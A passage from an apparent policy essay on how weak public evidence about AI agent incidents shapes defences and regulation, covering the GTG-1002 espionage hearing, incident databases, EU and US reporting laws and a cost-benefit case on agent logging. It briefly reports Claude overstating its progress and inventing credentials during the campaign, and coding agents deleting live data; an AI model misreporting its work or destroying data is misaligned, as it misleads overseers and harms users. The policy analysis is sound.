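This is right about which routes belong in the threat model. A convincing demonstration is enough to include one, and a serious flaw that is easy to fix deserves attention before anyone exploits it. Some defenses also work against many threats. OWASP advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past an AI model's instructions, and to limit what the model can do. An agent without permission to delete live data can't delete it, whether an attacker has tricked it or it has misunderstood its user. A company can remove that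 permission without knowing which is more common.

But companies can't defend equally against every possible threat. EC-Council counts 170 attack techniques in ATLAS alone. Some defenses also take work every day, such as having an employee approve each of an agent's actions. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often the employee would catch a serious mistake.

A rough calculation can show whether better data would change the decision. Suppose a company can afford either separate backups, which limit the damage from accidental deletions, or a filter on outgoing data, which limits theft. A deletion would cost it $50,000 and a theft $1 million. If the two defenses cost the same and work equally well, the filter is the better choice as long as there is more than one theft for every 20 deletions.

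If the public record lists ten deletions for every theft, the filter is the better choice. Thefts are probably easier to miss than deletions, and correcting for that would only strengthen the case for the filter. If the record lists 40 deletions for every theft, the backups are the better choice on the raw numbers. But the filter would be better if deletions were more than twice as likely as thefts to become public. That is quite possible, so the company shouldn't rely on the public count in this second case.

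A company's own logs are a better source than public incident reports because they also include the sessions in which nothing went wrong. If an agent has completed 3,000 similar sessions without a serious deletion, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of 3,000 clean sessions would be only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). This assumes that the company would have noticed a deletion and that future sessions will resemble past ones, so it should restart the count after giving the agent a new model or wider permissions. The method also works poorly for deliberate attacks, because 3,000 clean sessions may only mean that nobody has targeted the company yet.

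## What the flaws do to policy priorities

A company can check its own logs before it chooses a defense, but lawmakers usually depend on a few well-known cases, described by organizations with a stake in how lawmakers respond. At a congressional hearing on the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, most of the proposals didn't depend on the weakest claims about the attack. The main exception was the argument for keeping advanced chips from China. Laws that require companies to report incidents should eventually give officials better evidence, but they won't cover most ordinary agent failures, and the public will see few of the reports.

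### The hearing on GTG-1002

Thirteen days after Anthropic announced the campaign, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The committee's letter cited Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal story from the same day. The committee treated the story as additional support, although the Journal had interviewed Anthropic. Ten of the letter's twelve footnotes consist only of "Id at 1", legal shorthand for page 1 of the source just cited. Read strictly, all ten refer to the newspaper, even where the committee attributes a claim to Anthropic's report.

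The committee summarized the report fairly, though. It mentioned the decisions humans had made, and it noted that Claude had overstated its progress and invented credentials.

Members were less careful at the hearing on December 17. According to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), subcommittee chairman Josh Brecheen said the case showed that complex attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction". Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack "against our country". Andy Ogles, who chaired the other subcommittee, described it as an intentional attack to undermine the United States.

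Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified for the company. His written statement did not support these descriptions. He wrote that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at several points, that the models frequently hallucinated, and that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques. He described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may have been American, but he didn't say so.

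Graham left most of these qualifications out of his five-minute oral summary, where he called the campaign "largely autonomous". He also did not correct Magaziner's description of the targets when he answered the congressman's next question. He did correct another member who seemed to think that the attackers had broken into Anthropic. A witness has more reason to correct a mistake that embarrasses his employer than one that makes the employer's discovery sound more important.

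The mistake about the targets then spread. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the training company SANS, Lee wrote that the spies had attacked "approximately 30 US targets". *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covered the same hearing and correctly described the targets as global organizations.

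### Which claims the proposals needed

Politicians can cite a case to support a policy they already wanted, so a citation doesn't show that the case influenced them. The committee's letter shows that the committee called Anthropic as a witness because of GTG-1002. There is much less evidence that the case changed anyone's position. Representative Bennie Thompson cited Anthropic's report in a written statement that also called for renewing a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire in January regardless of the case. Magaziner and Representative Shri Thanedar criticized President Trump's recent decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information and continued chip controls.

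These proposals depend on different claims about the attack, some of which have better support than others.

| Proposal | What it mainly depends on | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help companies share threat information | Attackers used Claude Code against real organizations | B2 |
| Test models' hacking ability before release | Models can do this kind of work | Testers can check this directly |
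| Keep advanced chips from China | China was responsible, and its spies used Claude because they had nothing as good | B3 for responsibility; the reason for choosing Claude is a guess |

Graham wrote that it was no coincidence that the attackers used an American model, because US policy had limited China's access to computing power. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence of why they chose Claude, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who want the restricted chips. There are better arguments for these limits, including one that doesn't depend on GTG-1002. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who also testified, pointed out that American companies can't put safeguards into models that China trains for itself.

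The White House task force's quick response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications is a clearer example of influence on policy. The government mainly asked for more information, which was a proportionate response to a developer's account of its own model.

### Incident counts as policy evidence

TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reported that the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton, the database's lead editor, told Booth that greater media scrutiny of AI explained part of the rise. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* notes that incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. An official could therefore cite the rising total to argue that AI is becoming more dangerous, or the falling share to argue that it isn't, though neither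 figure measures how often AI causes harm.

The people who keep the incident lists sometimes encourage this use. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) calls the AI Incident Database, which he founded, "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world". But he and Atherton warn against treating the database as a census in the editors' guide they published a few months later, and officials should follow that guide.

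The databases have had a more useful influence on how officials define and record incidents. According to McGregor, the database helped lay the groundwork for the OECD's common reporting framework, which led to work on international standards. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* says the Commission wants its reporting rules to fit the OECD's framework and monitor. With shared definitions, officials could more easily match a company's confidential report with press coverage of the same event, even if the totals remain unreliable.

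### What vivid cases crowd out

In its February 2026 analysis of media coverage, the OECD found that some of its 14 themes gained share over time, some lost it, and others came and went. Because the shares add up to 100%, a surge of stories on one theme reduces the share of the others even if nothing about them has improved. Suppose newspapers published 100 stories about privacy out of 1,000 AI incident stories one year, and 150 out of 3,000 the next. Privacy's share would fall from 10% to 5% even though the number of privacy stories rose by half.

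There is a similar shift in the AI Incident Database. Booth reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems it cited most often before 2023. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reporters may have less to say about a problem their readers already know, so the shift doesn't mean that facial recognition has become safer.

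Gradual harms are especially easy to overlook. Mylius, who built the first version of MIT's tracker, told Booth that losses of privacy, rights and reliable information look less serious case by case but add up to significant harm. These losses rarely produce a single event that a committee can investigate. At the December hearing, Representative Delia Ramirez used a written statement to raise the Department of Homeland Security's own use of facial recognition and social media monitoring, while Ogles opened the questioning with the espionage case.

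The choice of case also affects which remedies lawmakers consider. A hearing about spies naturally leads to proposals on chips and intelligence sharing, while one about the PocketOS deletion would more likely have led to proposals for narrower agent permissions, separate backups, and rules on who pays when a supplier's product destroys a customer's data.

The flaws can even skew which companies lawmakers choose to regulate. In more than a third of the database's incidents since 2023, the AI developer is unknown. Atherton explained to Booth that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta but not the tool the scammer used. Lawmakers who rank companies by number of incidents could therefore focus on platforms and overlook the tools' developers.

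Officials would still be wrong to ignore the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) argues that news coverage can add social context to risk assessments that focus too narrowly on the technology. It also examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and politics, and this variation is a reason to read beyond the national press. Some cases are vivid because they reveal something new, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

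### What the reporting laws require

Officials would depend less on the press if companies had to report incidents directly. The EU, California and New York have all passed laws that require some direct reporting.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, after a serious incident | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies, but the rules that define high-risk systems do not yet |
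| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, after a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, after a safety incident | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

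Article 73 probably has little practical effect so far. Under the AI Act as the EU amended it in July, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements apply only from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) explains that the delay is meant to ensure the necessary standards and support are in place.

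Even in 2028, Article 73 will not cover most of the agent incidents in the public record. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, grading exams and controlling the electricity supply, and a coding agent at a startup usually does none of these. Article 55 is more relevant because it applies to a model's developer, however customers use the model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, according to the Commission, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one. But a serious incident generally involves a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, a major disruption of infrastructure, or a violation of fundamental rights. The Replit deletion probably wouldn't count, since Lemkin recovered the data.

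California's threshold is also high. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 mainly covers events that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the deception provision, but an ordinary deletion wouldn't qualify.

Outsiders won't see most of what companies report. The AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and receives their serious incident reports. The AI Office must publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name, but not the incident reports. California exempts incident reports submitted to the state from its public records law and provides for an anonymized annual summary.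 Officials will know more, but independent researchers will still have to rely on press stories and voluntary disclosures.

The AI Act's rules on preserving evidence may prove more valuable than the reports. The provider of a high-risk system investigates its own incidents, but must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. The AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to retain data and documents, and can appoint independent experts. It could therefore obtain the logs that Ezell and colleagues say an investigator needs, provided it acts before the company deletes them.

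### What AI could borrow from aviation

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It finds that few are designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. People are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), which introduces the draft guidance on Article 73, lists both early detection of risks and accountability among the article's aims. If the other industries are a guide, companies may report only the minimum the law requires.

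Aviation handles voluntary reports and accident investigations separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for groups such as pilots, flight attendants and technicians. NASA runs another, which removes names from reports. The FAA generally doesn't penalize people who use NASA's program to report an unintentional violation, unless it involves an accident or a crime. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps its conclusions about causes out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can state them frankly without deciding who is liable.

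AI has some confidential reporting, but no equivalent of the safety board. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* describes a MITRE site where companies can confidentially report attacks on their AI systems. The outside investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead only because both companies agreed.

Several reporting channels also help officials corroborate incidents and estimate how many they are missing. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources. When analysts know what share of incidents is reported, they can estimate the total. At 91%, 910 reports would mean about 1,000 collisions. Analysts can't do this for AI agents, because nobody knows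 whether the databases contain half of all serious failures or one in a thousand.

The comparison has limits because a bird strike is easy to define and often leaves physical evidence, whereas AI agents do many kinds of work and can fail without anyone noticing. AI companies also have more to fear from keeping records. McGregor argues that a detailed account of a harm could help plaintiffs sue the company that wrote it, and cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction. The companies that best understand AI failures may therefore be the most reluctant to record them.

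McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. Governments have handled security reports for decades, and companies resist them less than reports that could establish liability. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define both security and safety incidents and begin with voluntary reporting.

This advice is realistic, but following it would reinforce an existing bias. Security reports would cover cases like GTG-1002 but not accidental deletions, and accidents made up nearly half of the 21 agent incidents recounted earlier. Governments could reduce this bias by opening a small voluntary channel for reporting accidents at the same time.

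McGregor also advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. This could make products safer, but a customer whose data an agent destroyed also needs to know what happened. The aviation approach seems fairer because it protects the investigators' conclusions without hiding the facts from the people who were harmed.

### Whether to act on weak evidence

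Officials often have to decide before anyone can confirm what happened, and waiting may not help. Logs expire, and companies and their customers may settle privately. Models also change so quickly that by the time investigators understand an incident, few people may still be using the model involved. If officials wait for a confirmed case before regulating a catastrophic risk, that case could be the disaster they wanted to prevent.

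But acting too early also has drawbacks. A rule based on the wrong explanation can burden companies without fixing the real problem. The companies that supply the evidence may benefit from the rule, and each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. Some decisions also can't be undone, such as the United States going to war in Iraq partly on the basis of claims from the informant Curveball, whom American officers had never questioned.

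A simple calculation shows why both arguments can be right. Leaving aside the value of waiting for more information, a measure is worthwhile if:

probability that the claim is true × harm the measure would then prevent > cost of the measure

If a rule would prevent $20 million of harm, officials need to be more than 5% confident in the claim behind it to justify a cost of $1 million, and more than 75% confident to justify a cost of $15 million. A rule's expected cost is lower if officials can drop it when the claim turns out to be false. Lawmakers can make the rule easier to drop by giving it an expiry date. The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI shows that legislatures do change their plans, although companies won't recover everything they had already spent on compliance.

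The formula is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough harm can use it to justify almost any rule, however improbable the harm. Officials should therefore also ask for good evidence that the harm could happen in the way described, such as a well-documented case or a convincing demonstration. Even rules that each impose a small burden can add up to a large one, so each still needs a reason.

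### A duty to keep logs and a ban

Suppose a government is considering two responses to coding agents that delete live business data. One would require the companies that supply agents to keep session logs for a year. The other would ban giving agents permission to change or delete live data. The AI Act contains a milder version of the first, a requirement to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but the EU has postponed that requirement too.

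The figures here are invented. Suppose 100,000 companies use such agents and a serious deletion costs $250,000 on average. The public record proves that deletions happen, but it is consistent with anything from 500 to 10,000 serious ones a year. Keeping the logs would cost suppliers $10 million a year in total, and investigators could use the logs to find faults and prevent a fifth of the deletions. The ban would prevent all of them, but each company would lose $40,000 a year in useful work, or $4 billion in total.

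| | Keep logs for a year | Ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual cost | $10 million | $4 billion |
| Savings for each deletion that would otherwise occur | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Deletions a year needed to break even | 200 | 16,000 |
| Net result with 500 deletions | Gain of $15 million | Loss of $3.9 billion |
| Net result with 10,000 deletions | Gain of $490 million | Loss of $1.5 billion |

Officials can choose between the logging duty and the ban without knowing the true number of deletions, because the logging duty is worthwhile at every number in the range and the ban at none. To justify the logging duty, they mainly need to know that serious deletions happen and that investigators often lack the logs. The Replit case, which received an F1, is enough to show that serious deletions happen. Justifying the ban would require evidence that deletions are far more common than the range allows.

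The estimate that logs would prevent a fifth of the deletions can be challenged, but even with only 500 deletions a year, the duty would pay for itself if it prevented 8% of them. Privacy is a more serious objection, because session logs can contain customers' confidential data. The government would need to limit who can read the logs and require suppliers to delete them after the year is up.

The conclusion about the ban could change if the losses were much larger. At $5 million per deletion, the ban would break even at 800 deletions a year, which is within the possible range. Officials then couldn't tell from the public record whether the ban was worthwhile, but they might be able to tell from a year of logs.
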